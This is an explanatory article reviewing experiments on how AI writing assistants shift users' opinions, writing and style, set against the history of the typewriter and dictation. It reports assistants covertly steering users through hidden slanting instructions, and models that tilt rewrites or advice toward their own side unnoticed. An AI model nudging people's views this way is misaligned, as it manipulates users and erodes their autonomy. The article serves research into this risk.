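# How AI writing assistants change users' opinions and style, compared with earlier writing tools

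## What writing assistants do and what they can change

An AI writing assistant is software that suggests, drafts or rewrites text. Nearly all current ones run on a large language model, a program that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Some assistants are built into email programs and word processors. Others are general chatbots, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which people ask to draft or correct text. Researchers have begun to test whether using an assistant changes what a text argues and what its writer thinks afterwards, whether it makes different people's texts more alike, and whether it changes readers' impressions of the writer.

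### How a suggestion comes about

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. If somebody has typed "I think the yearly maths test is", the model might give "a" a probability of 0.20 and "not" a probability of 0.10, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it has a phrase, a sentence or a whole email.

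The software usually draws each token at random, weighted by the probabilities, rather than always taking the most probable one. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable tokens. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. In the example, "a" is twice as likely as "not" at T = 1 and four times as likely at T = 0.5. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, set the temperature of their experimental assistant at 0.85 because they wanted its suggestions to vary.

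Anything that makes some continuations more probable than others also makes an assistant more likely to suggest some opinions and phrasings, even though it has no list of opinions to consult. The first such influence is the training data. If the texts a developer collected mostly praise school tests, the assistant is more likely to continue a sentence about school tests with praise. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, cite earlier research in which suggestions inherited the dominant views of the training texts. They argue that this holds for supposedly neutral assistants too, since any suggestion has to use some framing or example and leave out others.

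Developers then train the model further on human preferences. Usually, human evaluators compare two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model to make similar answers more likely. The assistant's suggestions therefore reflect the evaluators' tastes and the guidelines they work under. If evaluators tend to prefer polite, orderly paragraphs to blunt ones, users will get polite, orderly paragraphs whether or not they write that way themselves.

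Hidden instructions are the easiest part of a writing assistant to change. A developer can have the software place extra text before the user's own, run the model on both, and show only the continuation. Jakesch and colleagues did this with a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Their participants wrote about whether social media is good for society, and the software put a hidden request before each text to explain why it is good or, for other participants, why it is bad. When a participant argued hard for the other side, the continuations followed the participant, because the participant's sentences were also part of the text the model was continuing. The researchers therefore inserted a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, which steered the continuations back to the chosen side. An opinionated assistant is one that favours one side of a question in this way.

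### Three forms of help

An inline suggestion, also called autocomplete, is text proposed at the cursor as a person writes. For example, after someone types "Thanks for the notes, I'll", the words "get back to you by Friday" might appear in grey. The writer can accept, change or ignore them. Gmail's suggestions are on by default, and pressing Tab accepts them, according to Google's *Use Smart Compose in Gmail*. Bhat and colleagues call inline suggestions the most common way AI suggestions enter people's writing.

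An assistant can draft a text from a prompt or from notes. A user enters "say no to Thursday's panel, friendly, offer March" and gets back a complete email. Some tools don't need notes. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* gives the example of an aunt who asks whether to bring cake instead of pie to a family gathering. Gmail drafts the reply from the conversation, in the user's usual tone, and the user edits or approves it.

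Rewriting starts from text the user has already written and ranges from grammar fixes to a new draft. For example, "Due to the fact that the room isn't free we are going to have to move the meeting" becomes "The room isn't free, so we need to move the meeting." The category has widened to include changes that older proofreading tools would have left to the author. According to Google's *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026), Gmail's Proofread tool covers conciseness, sentence structure and word choice as well as spelling and grammar.

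The forms differ in how much the writer has settled before the assistant contributes. With an inline suggestion the writer has begun a sentence, with drafting the writer may have only an intention, and with rewriting the whole text exists. The amount of suggested text also matters. According to *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), Dhillon and colleagues found in 2024 that sentence-length suggestions did not improve the quality of people's writing. Paragraph-length suggestions improved both quality and productivity, but the writers felt less satisfied and less that the text was theirs.

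### How widely people use them

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, estimated that around 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and found that writing was its main use at work. A year later, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) put the number of users at more than 1 billion. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, quote global figures from OpenAI in which writing accounts for 28.1% of all messages and 39.6% of messages about work. The category includes translation, summaries and fiction as well as emails and reports. The pattern at work does not seem limited to rich countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate paper on India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports that writing is the largest work use in each of the four, at 28 to 42% of work conversations.

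At work, people ask for changes to their own text at least as often as for new text. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 175,274 prompts to the chat version of Microsoft's M365 Copilot from one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter of them asked for edits to a text. In an earlier sample, from June to September 2025, the share of prompts for refining content rose from under 22% to 28.5%. Neither sample includes help that appears directly in a document or an email, outside the chat. Usage statistics generally have this weakness, because they count chatbot messages but mostly miss accepted inline suggestions, though Gmail alone has 3 billion users.

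Surveys show more modest use. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adult US citizens, 16% said they used AI tools to help them write at least once a week and 54% said they never did. Among those who used them, 45% had reworded individual sentences, 32% had revised whole documents or messages, and 14% had sent an entire AI-written text without editing it. Respondents may well not count inline text suggestions as an AI tool, and some may prefer not to disclose other AI use.

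Estimates based on the texts themselves are higher, at least in biomedical research. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, searched 1.19 million open-access papers for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT's release. One such word, "these", appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% predicted from the 2018 to 2022 trend. Without assistants, 67% of abstracts would have lacked the word, so the 17-point increase implies that assistants changed at least 17/67, or about 25%, of abstracts. Using other marker words and sets of words raises this minimum, which reached 89% for full papers in December 2025. The estimate depends on the old trend being a fair guide to how scientists would now write without assistants, and some may have picked up the new vocabulary from reading it. It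 also counts a paper with one polished paragraph the same as a paper drafted entirely by a model. Still, it roughly agrees with surveys of scientists. For 2025 as a whole, the estimate was 37% for countries where most people speak English natively and 72% for the rest.

### Four things that can change

Suppose a teacher thinks her state should drop its yearly maths test for nine-year-olds, and she uses an assistant to write a post about it for her town's online group. At least four things might turn out differently than if she had written the post without one.

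The expressed opinion is the stance that readers or raters judge the finished text to take, which can differ from the writer's own opinion. Suppose a woman who wants a school test abolished is writing a post about it. She types "The test does tell us" and accepts the suggestion "which schools need more help". She thinks the point is fair and adds another sentence along the same lines. Most readers would say that the finished post defends the test, but the next morning she still wants it gone.

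Her attitude is the opinion she gives when somebody asks her separately from the text. It can change even if her post doesn't. For example, she might read five suggestions in favour of the test, reject them all, and publish what she would have published anyway, but then answer "unsure" on a survey where she would once have answered "drop it". Such a change is an attitude shift when researchers measure it against a control group or an earlier answer and can trace it to the assistant.

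A writing assistant can also change style alone. For example, it might rewrite a teacher's post to a neighbourhood group from "The kids hate it and so do I" to "My students and I both strongly dislike it." Her claim and belief stay the same, and her neighbours, who know her, think no differently of her. But the post sounds less like her, and if everyone in the group uses the same tool, it also differs less from the other posts.

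An assistant can also change how readers picture the writer, including how old, educated, confident or well informed she seems. Suppose a teacher drafts a post against a test, beginning "After eleven years of teaching nine-year-olds", and asks the assistant for a shorter version. The assistant cuts only those words. The post still opposes the test in her own phrasing, but strangers now take her for an annoyed parent. A systematic difference between how readers see people through their own texts and through assisted ones is a distortion.

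The four will often change together. If a post's stance changes, for example, so does what readers think its author believes. But evidence that one has changed is not evidence that the others have, so Jakesch and colleagues had crowd workers label the stance of each sentence participants wrote, and asked the participants themselves about social media in a later survey.

### Terms for reading the experiments

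Suppose 200 people write a post about school tests, and rate the tests from 1 (drop them) to 7 (keep them) before and after writing. Half write with an assistant that favours tests, and the other half, the control group, write without one. The assisted writers' average rating rises from 3.8 to 4.5. Some of that 0.7 rise may not be due to the assistant, because thinking about a subject for ten minutes can change people's answers. If the control group's average rises from 3.8 to 4.0, then 0.2 of the rise would have happened anyway and the assistant accounts for the other 0.5.

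Random assignment means that chance decides who gets the assistant. If 200 people chose for themselves, 60 of the 100 who took it might already favour tests, against 40 of the 100 who declined, so the groups would differ by 20 people before anyone saw a suggestion. Assigning them at random removes most of this gap. If 100 of the 200 favour tests, each group gets about 50 of them, and more than 95% of the time it gets between 43 and 57. Statistical tests exist largely to judge whether a result is bigger than the remaining imbalance could produce.

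Whether a difference of 0.5 points is large depends on how much the answers vary. The effect size d is the difference between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how far answers typically lie from the average. With averages of 4.5 and 4.0 and a standard deviation of 2, d is 0.25. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.25 means that a randomly chosen assisted writer rates the tests higher than a randomly chosen control writer about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

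Many studies report an odds ratio for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a post argues for tests. If 75 of 100 assisted posts argue for tests and 50 of 100 control posts do, the odds are 75 to 25, or 3, in the assisted group and 50 to 50, or 1, in the control group, so the odds ratio is 3. The assisted writers are only 1.5 times as likely to argue for tests, however, because their share is 75% rather than 50%. When an outcome is common, a difference between groups always looks larger as an odds ratio than as a ratio of shares.

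Some researchers think assistants persuade their users by making some opinions easier to write than others. Others think every new writing tool, from the typewriter to the predictive keyboard, has changed writing, and that language models continue this history. Still others think the main effect is on style and variety, as people who use the same few assistants write increasingly alike.

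## The view that writing with AI changes people's opinions

The argument that AI writing assistants persuade their users comes mostly from a group of researchers around Mor Naaman, a professor of information science at Cornell University. Maurice Jakesch started the work as a doctoral student there, and Sterling Williams-Ceci, another doctoral student, led its largest study. The researchers argue that an assistant that produces one view more often than its opposite moves users towards that view, in both their writing and their beliefs, and that most users do not notice.

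### Latent persuasion

In the familiar kind of persuasion, someone writes a message to make an audience believe something. Advertisers do this, and chatbots now can too. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* describes two papers from December 2025. In *Nature*, researchers reported that a brief exchange with a chatbot shifted voters' preferences on candidates and policies. In *Science*, another team reported that the most persuasive chatbots offered many facts, and that the chatbots with the highest density of facts also made the most inaccurate claims. Whether or not such a message is accurate, it is an argument that the user can check for flaws.

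Jakesch and colleagues suggest that a writing assistant might change people's opinions by making some views easier to express than others, which they call latent persuasion. The idea comes from research on nudges, which change what people do by making one choice more convenient than another. For example, more employees end up with a pension if their employer enrols them unless they object. Similarly, a teacher may only have to press Tab to write that the yearly maths test is useful, while writing that it is useless means finding the words herself. Nobody has argued for the view, and it appears in her own post under her own name. "The process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded," Naaman told Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. He said it feels to the writer like expressing their own thoughts with some help.

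If this view is right, a model can influence opinions without anyone intending it to. Anyone who reads the pension form can see which box the employer has ticked, but a model's preference shows up only over many suggestions, may differ between products and users, and may be an accident that even the developer does not know about. The influence can also reach beyond the writer, because other people read the teacher's post and a developer may train the next model on her text. Jakesch and colleagues therefore worry less about one writer's change of mind than about the same small influence on millions of people who share a model.

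### The 2023 experiment

To test the idea, Jakesch and colleagues built a web page that looked like a Reddit discussion and asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences in reply to a post about whether social media is good for society. They took the question from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on disputed issues, because it is politically relevant but most people are still willing to think about it. They randomly assigned 507 participants to a control group that wrote without help, 508 to a group whose assistant favoured social media, and 491 to a group whose assistant opposed it.

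The assistant worked like email autocomplete but offered more text. When a participant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the software requested a continuation. Grey text began to appear letter by letter about a second and a half after the pause and continued for at least two sentences. Participants could press Tab to accept one word at a time or use a button to get a different suggestion.

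Hidden instructions to GPT-3 steered the suggestions toward the chosen side. Raters judged a sample and found that 86% of the full sentences took the intended side and another 8% were balanced. When the participant had already begun the sentence, only 62% of the completions took the intended side.

To judge the posts, the researchers split them into 9,223 sentences and had 500 other people label the sentences as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither. When two raters labelled the same sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. In the later survey, the researchers did not ask the main question, whether social media is good for society overall, straight after the post, so that it would look less like a check on what participants had just written.

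### What they wrote

The control group was slightly critical of social media, calling it bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Participants with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). Those with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24).

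"Twice as likely" is easy to misread, however. Waldron reported that people were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, but the researchers counted sentences. The figures also come from a logistic regression, which normally yields odds ratios. If they are odds ratios, the effects are still large: the favourable assistant raised the share of sentences praising social media from 28% to about 44%, and the critical one raised the share attacking it from 38% to about 55%. When the researchers scored each sentence from −1 for bad to 1 for good, the posts in each assisted group differed from the control group's by 0.29, an effect size of 0.5.

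People in the control group tended to open with two positive sentences, follow them with two critical ones and end with a critical conclusion. Assisted writers also began more positively than they ended, but their posts were more favourable or more critical than the control group's from the first sentence onwards, depending on which assistant they used.

Participants earned $1.50 for a six-minute task, but few simply accepted whatever the assistant suggested. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and another 25% with the assistant, typically by starting a sentence and accepting the rest. They accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, and one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of the post.

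Writers who used the assistant did not save much time, either. Bhat and colleagues, a team that includes Jakesch and Naaman, later analyzed keystroke logs from 1,291 of these sessions. On average, 31% of an assisted essay came from the assistant, but the writers finished in about 250 seconds, compared with 269 seconds for the control group. Someone who only wanted to finish could have saved much more time.

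Haste played some part. Among participants who finished in under 160 seconds, the gap between assisted and control posts was 0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Jakesch and colleagues conclude that convenience added to the effect but cannot explain all of it. The comparison is a little muddled because accepting suggestions saves time, so the people who accepted most end up in the fast group. That problem matters least for the slow writers, whose posts still shifted by an effect size of 0.34.

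The logs also show that the assistants changed what people wrote about. "Addiction and distraction" made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' finished posts. Bhat and colleagues calculated that the odds of a person writing about a topic were 3.97 times as high if they had seen at least one suggestion on it, and 1.65 times as high counting only words they had typed themselves. Part of this association surely arises because someone who starts a sentence about addiction will get suggestions about addiction. But that cannot explain the difference between the two assisted groups, because the researchers assigned the assistants at random.

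### What they said afterwards

The survey is the more important half of the experiment, because it would not be very surprising if people accepted a tool's wording in their posts without changing their opinions. In the control group, 35% answered that social media is good for society and 33% that it is not. Among people who wrote with the favourable assistant, 45% answered that it is good, an effect size of 0.22. The critical assistant shifted answers in the opposite direction, with an effect size of 0.19.

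About one more person in ten called social media good after writing with the favourable assistant than in the control group. This effect was less than half as large as the effect on the posts, so many participants must have written something that leaned the assistant's way and then given the answer they would have given anyway. But the change in opinion appeared after about four minutes of using an assistant that the researchers had presented as a support tool.

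Most participants saw no slant in the assistant's suggestions. Only 10% of those who shared its view thought the suggestions were not balanced and reasonable, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it, and more than half of those who disagreed still called them balanced. About 34% of participants who shared the assistant's view said it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with about 20% of those who did not. Only 15% of the people it contradicted said that it lacked knowledge or expertise. Holders of this view argue that latent persuasion differs from advertising in this respect, because people discount an advertisement when they know its purpose, but a writer who believes the suggestions are balanced has no reason to discount them.

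The split between people who agreed and people who disagreed with the assistant is not fully reliable. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants at the end of the task what they had believed beforehand, because people who have just stated a view tend to stick to it. By then the assistant had already affected those answers, by 14% of a standard deviation, so some people it had persuaded will have remembered agreeing with it all along. The comparison of 45% with 35% is unaffected because it does not depend on anyone's earlier opinion. The findings about who accepted more suggestions and who noticed the slant are less certain, and the experiment could not measure how any one person's opinion changed.

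Participants might also have worked out what the study was about and given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked about the study's purpose, about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions. Most of the others thought it was about views on social media or how people use writing assistants. Jakesch and colleagues take this as evidence that guessing did not explain the result. It is some evidence, but 14% is not negligible compared with a difference of ten percentage points, and not everyone who guesses the purpose will admit it.

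### The 2026 experiments

Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues returned to the question in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, and addressed several of these doubts. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 participants, recording their plan before collecting the data.

In the first experiment described in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in education. A control group wrote without help. A second group had an assistant based on GPT-3.5, whose suggestions of about 24 words always favoured testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing.

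People who wrote with the assistant changed their opinions more than people who read the list of arguments. If the assistant in the 2023 study had influenced writers only by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of, the list should have worked as well. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes that the information in the suggestions does not fully explain the influence. It may still explain part of it. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of writing with a machine, because the list came all at once, while the suggestions came one by one, when the writer had paused and was looking for something to say.

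The researchers measured attitudes on a scale from 1 (no) to 5 (yes), with 3 meaning "not sure". On average, the assisted group ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the control group, as if about half the people had moved one step, for example from "not sure" to 4. The opinions in the essays shifted in the same direction.

Dolan reports that the shift also occurred among the roughly 30% of assisted participants who accepted none of the suggested words, though this claim calls for some caution.

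Participants who accepted no suggestions chose not to, so they probably include more opponents of testing than the control group does. That would make a shift towards testing look smaller, but the group may also differ in ways that make it look larger. Williams-Ceci, quoted in Dolan, says attitudes shifted "even including participants who did not actually accept the suggestions", which could describe either an average over all participants or a result for this group alone. She concludes only that exposure to the suggestions "may be enough" to shift attitudes.

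In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having each of them write about one of four randomly chosen topics: the death penalty, whether felons should be allowed to vote, genetically modified organisms, and fracking, which is the extraction of oil and gas by forcing liquid into rock. The assistant now ran on GPT-4 and leaned liberal on some questions and conservative on others. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant answering "Should the death penalty be illegal?" typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that it should be, because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Assisted participants moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's side, while the control group did not move.

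This design solves the problem with prior opinions. The researchers had recorded each person's view several weeks before the task, so few people would have felt bound by their earlier answer. The study also largely answers a question Jakesch and colleagues left open in 2023, whether their finding would carry over to subjects on which people hold firm views, because the death penalty is such a subject. And because the assistant's slant was liberal on some questions and conservative on others, a general drift to the left or right among people who write about politics cannot explain the result.

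The doubt about participants guessing the purpose is smaller than it was, though some of it is left. The final survey in the first experiment mixed the question about testing with questions on unrelated subjects. The list group is useful here too. A page of arguments for testing, handed over before the task, is a much plainer hint of what the researchers might like to hear than grey text at the cursor, and yet it moved people less. About three quarters of the assisted participants told the researchers that the suggestions were reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. It is hard to play along with a slant that one has not seen. (Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift either.)

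### Who took part

Both studies recruited people online, so the second does not answer the objection that such people are not typical users. The 2023 participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to do surveys and small tasks. Their average age was 38, about six in ten leaned liberal, and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree. Random assignment does not make such a sample representative of the public. Somebody writing for $1.50 about a question that a stranger has chosen also has less at stake than a teacher whose neighbours will read her post, and may accept a suggestion that the teacher would delete.

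The closest available answer comes from a study of data analysis rather than writing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, of the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, had 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of cause and effect) analyse a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. At four points in the analysis, and again for the recommendation, two options were defensible. A coin flip decided which one the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

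The practitioners chose the option the agent favored in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they later had to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The practitioners were experts working in their own field, so inexperience or indifference cannot fully explain why participants in the earlier studies went along. But Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the practitioners were persuaded or simply went along with the agent. A coding agent that argues for an option is also more like a colleague than like autocomplete.

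An experiment from outside the Cornell group also gives this view some support. In the University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked?*, evaluators used an AI assistant to write about job candidates called John and Jennifer. When its suggestions were neutral, or described Jennifer in the warm terms stereotypically used for women, the evaluators offered her a significantly lower salary than John. When the suggestions described her as analytical and confident, the gap largely disappeared, and evaluators were more likely to see her as a trusted leader. The assistant's suggestions therefore affected a decision about pay rather than a political opinion.

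### Assistants that nobody told to take sides

The most serious objection is that the researchers built the slant into the assistants. This is true of both the 2023 and 2026 studies, so the later one does not resolve the objection. Jakesch and colleagues say they made the slant strong to find out how much influence was possible and whether somebody could abuse it. They expect that deployed assistants will usually have less definite opinions. Bhat and colleagues defend the slanted assistant as an extreme case that makes the process easier to see, but they accept that the persuasive effects may depend on the slant and that their strongest conclusions concern assistants with an opinion.

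People who hold this view reply that somebody will build biased assistants on purpose. Naaman told Scientific American, in *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*, that deliberate bias had become a very plausible scenario. In 2023, Waldron noted that some organisations had announced plans for an alternative to ChatGPT with more conservative views. In the first experiment, two short hidden instructions were enough to bias the assistant.

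Training alone can give a model a slant. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* calls this latent bias and distinguishes it from prompting bias, which comes from instructions. All the Cornell writing experiments used prompting bias, so they don't show whether latent bias is large enough to matter.

*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) compares texts that people wrote for or against something with rewrites of them by the model gpt-5.6-luna. The rewriting turned 20.8% of the texts against gun control into texts in favour, but only 0.6% of the texts in favour into texts against. For feminism the figures were 18.8% and 0.9%. On the death penalty the shift was mostly towards opposition, with 11.2% of the supportive texts becoming opposed and 1.6% of the opposed texts becoming supportive. On cloning the changes in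 the two directions nearly cancelled out.

These stances are predicted, so some of the flips may be classification errors, and a model that softens a blunt "no" may produce text that looks like a "yes". But agreeable wording alone would not turn supporters of the death penalty into opponents.

Something similar happens when people ask for advice. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) first establishes which side of a question a model picks when it has to choose, then compares its replies to a user who leans towards that side and one who leans against it. In some examples, both users get the same even-handed framing with no stated disagreement, yet both replies push towards the model's side, slightly more so for the user who disagrees.

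An assistant that backs one side in most of its suggestions changes people's stated opinions, at least for a short time. A model without instructions also favours one side on many questions, but less consistently, and its effect on users' opinions has to be extrapolated. Jakesch and colleagues point out that their participants used the assistant once, whereas people will use a deployed one repeatedly, so the effects of even a weak slant might add up. The effect might also fade if regular users learn to skim past the suggestions or switch them off. And many of the things people write with autocomplete, such as a reply about a meeting, don't involve opinions that a slant could change.

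Naaman extrapolates from the experiments to elections, telling Science News that to flip one, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". Small numbers of votes can decide close elections, and a widely used assistant reaches far more than 20,000 people. But the experiments didn't test two of his assumptions, that the shift in opinion measured soon after writing lasts until polling day and that opinions about a candidate change as easily as opinions about fracking.

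## The view that new writing tools have always changed writing

Critics expected the pencil, the typewriter and the word processor to damage writing, but each became ordinary. People who think the worry about writing assistants is overdone can cite this history. Another reading is that the tools did change how people think, and users stopped noticing. Researchers can test parts of both readings, because many writers switched tools mid-career and left texts from before and after.

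### From alarm to routine

Dennis Baron, a linguist at the University of Illinois, has argued most fully that alarm gives way to acceptance. Baron, in *A Better Pencil*, sets the complaints about computers beside the reception of typewriters, pencils and clay tablets. Sceptics blamed computers for speeding writing up until it became reckless, for trivialising it, and even for destroying the English language. Times Higher Education's *A Better Pencil* (2010), a review of the book, sums up the pattern. People at first distrust a new tool as unreliable, or fear for grammar and civilisation, and a generation later they use it without a thought. (The reviewer found the book genial but not very sharp.)

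The pencil is Baron's favourite case because few people now think of it as technology. According to *Dennis Baron*, a summary of one of his essays in the online journal Kairos, many people at first saw no need for a portable writing tool, and schools did much to make the pencil normal. The summary adds that people find uses for a tool that its makers did not plan, and that readers of a new kind of writing need a way to tell that a text is genuine, as a signature does on paper. In the essay itself, *From Pencils to Pixels*, Baron remarks that "we take word processing as a given", although the computer was then the latest tool to promise or threaten a change in literacy.

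This is good evidence of how people feel about writing tools, but weaker evidence of what the tools did, because people can get used to a tool just as easily whether or not it changed their writing. If everyone in a town began writing shorter letters over the same ten years, short letters would seem normal and nobody would still be writing long ones to compare them with. Baron's pattern also comes from tools that survived, so it leaves out any that people tried, disliked and dropped for good reasons.

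### Tools that reshape thought

Walter Ong, a literary scholar who studied the shift from spoken to written culture, held that writing changes the mind itself rather than just aiding it from outside. Hassan explains in *How Typing Transformed Nietzsche's Consciousness* that Ong thought this change began about 3,000 years ago and gave literate people a new way to order their thoughts. On this view, a new tool still matters after everyone has accepted it, and may matter most then.

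The German media theorist Friedrich Kittler went further, opening *Gramophone, Film, Typewriter* with the claim that media determine our situation. His main example is Friedrich Nietzsche, one of the first philosophers to use a typewriter, who wrote to a friend that "our writing tools are also working on our thoughts". According to Kittler, the typewriter changed Nietzsche's prose "from arguments to aphorisms, from thoughts to puns, from rhetoric to telegram style". *Nietzsche secondo Kittler* (Striano, 2021) starts from Kittler's claim about media to discuss his views on Nietzsche.

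Hassan, a media scholar at the University of Melbourne, also points to Nietzsche's output, which rose from four books between 1870 and 1881 to ten in the seven years to 1888, although he was nearly blind. Hassan credits the typewriter with both the faster pace and a new kind of thinking. He contrasts the flow of a pen with the separate keystrokes of a typewriter, which he regards as an early digital form of expression.

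### Nietzsche's six weeks

This story is doubtful because Nietzsche hardly used the machine. It was a writing ball, a portable typewriter with keys on a rounded surface, invented by the Danish teacher Rasmus Malling-Hansen. According to Klassik Stiftung Weimar's *Friedrich Nietzsche's writing ball*, it reached Nietzsche's winter lodgings in Genoa in February 1882. Eichberg, who directs the Nietzsche documentation centre in Naumburg, reports in *Die Feder kritzelt* that Nietzsche gave it up after six weeks. His account of Nietzsche's pens and notebooks suggests that a typewriter played little part in the later books. Nietzsche made notes in pencil on his walks and copied them out in ink. More than 40 of the notebooks survive. He praised one make of steel pen in letters from 1883 and 1887, and he was still using it in 1888.

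Estimates of how much Nietzsche typed vary a little. International Rasmus Malling-Hansen Society's *Friedrich Nietzsche and his typewriter* gives a figure of about 60 typescripts. *The Author Signal* (Berry and Rybicki, 2012) cites Nietzsche's editors, who listed 15 letters, a postcard and 34 loose sheets, including some poems. Nietzsche therefore wrote the ten books that Hassan counts almost entirely with pencil and pen, with some dictation. Nietzsche-Haus' *Nietzsche's estate in the UNESCO Memory of the World Register* reports that he dictated for a few hours a day to a visitor, Louise Röder-Wiederhold, in the summer of 1885, and that part of that text went into *Beyond Good and Evil*.

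The journey to Genoa had damaged Nietzsche's typewriter, and the Malling-Hansen Society relates that a mechanic who knew nothing about typewriters made the damage worse. Nietzsche also needed the mechanic's help whenever the ribbon ran out, because he didn't know how to reverse it. These problems change how his famous remark reads. He was writing to Heinrich Köselitz, a composer, who had suggested that the instrument might lead him to a new idiom. Nietzsche agreed, and the reason he gave was the difficulty of typing long sentences. In the sentence after the remark, which Eichberg quotes in German, he complains about this, asking when he will ever get his fingers to press out a long sentence.

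That effect is believable, though smaller than the one Kittler claimed. If a tool makes long sentences tiring, its user will probably write short ones while using it. Jakesch and colleagues' idea of latent persuasion is that a tool can make one opinion easier to express than another, much as the writing ball made short sentences easier to write than long ones.

The dates also count against the stronger claim. Eichberg places Nietzsche's turn from academic prose to aphorisms in the years of wandering after he resigned his professorship in Basel in May 1879. He got a typewriter almost three years after resigning. Illness, travel and freedom from university life could also explain the change, and they lasted much longer than the six weeks he used the typewriter.

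Berry and Rybicki tried to settle the matter by counting words. Stylometry, the statistical study of style, relies mostly on very common words such as "the", "of" and "but", because writers use them without much thought and at fairly steady rates whatever the subject. For example, "but" might make up 0.6% of one book and 0.3% of another, while the average over all the books is 0.5% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The first book is one standard deviation above the average and the second two below, so they are three standard deviations apart. The Delta measure averages such gaps over many common words, and software then groups the texts with the smallest average gaps.

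Berry and Rybicki ran this test on six of Nietzsche's books. It separated the two from 1872 and 1878 from the four published between 1883 and 1888, and 10,000-word pieces of the books grouped the same way. In one passage they treat the split as empirical support for Kittler, but elsewhere they say it might be the ordinary change in a writer's style over a career and that the cause needs more investigation. The cautious reading is clearly better, because Nietzsche typed none of the six books. The test therefore compares handwriting with handwriting, and it would give the same result for any writer whose style changed between 1878 and 1883, whatever the reason.

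### Authors who began to dictate

Authors who switched from handwriting to dictation for years are a better test than Nietzsche, who changed tools only briefly. People expected dictation to change writing a great deal. Hoover's *Modes of Composition and the Durability of Style in Literature* (2021) opens with Robert Lincoln O'Brien, who wrote more than a century ago that the typewriter (which invited dictation), shorthand and above all the telegraph were bound to have a marked influence on English style. He also predicted, wrongly, that the nobler kind of literature would still be written in old-fashioned ways.

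Henry James is the standard example. His late novels have long, winding sentences that many readers find obscure, and critics usually date the late style to the end of the 1890s. In 1896, halfway through *What Maisie Knew*, James began to dictate because his wrist hurt. Theodora Bosanquet, his most famous typist, thought the new style might owe more to dictation than to any deep change in James himself. Some of his friends claimed they could tell which chapter was the first he had dictated. The story spread into study guides, Wikipedia and the manual of a speech-recognition program.

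David Hoover, a professor of English at New York University, could find no one who had offered solid evidence for this claim. In *Modes of Composition in Henry James*, he compared the seven earliest novels with the eight latest and listed every word at least three times as frequent in one group as in the other. He then measured what share of each work these "early" and "late" words made up. The early words decline steadily through James's career and the late words rise steadily, with no jump in 1896. The pattern also holds for works from the middle of his career that Hoover had not used to build the lists, so it is not just a product of how he chose the words.

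Hoover next looked within *What Maisie Knew*, where a break should be easiest to see. He grouped the chapters by their most common words, using lists of between 100 and 990 words, and none of the groupings suggested a point where James had changed his method. Punctuation, word length and range of vocabulary showed no break either. Average sentence length falls unevenly through the novel, which counts against the idea that dictation made James ramble. Hoover attributes the fall to a growing share of dialogue.

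Most of Hoover's evidence concerns James's vocabulary, but the late style lies more in his syntax, as Hoover acknowledges. Sentence length and punctuation are only rough measures of syntax. Someone who believes the dictation theory could still argue that James's clauses became more tangled without becoming longer, but they would have to show this and explain why everything else changed so smoothly.

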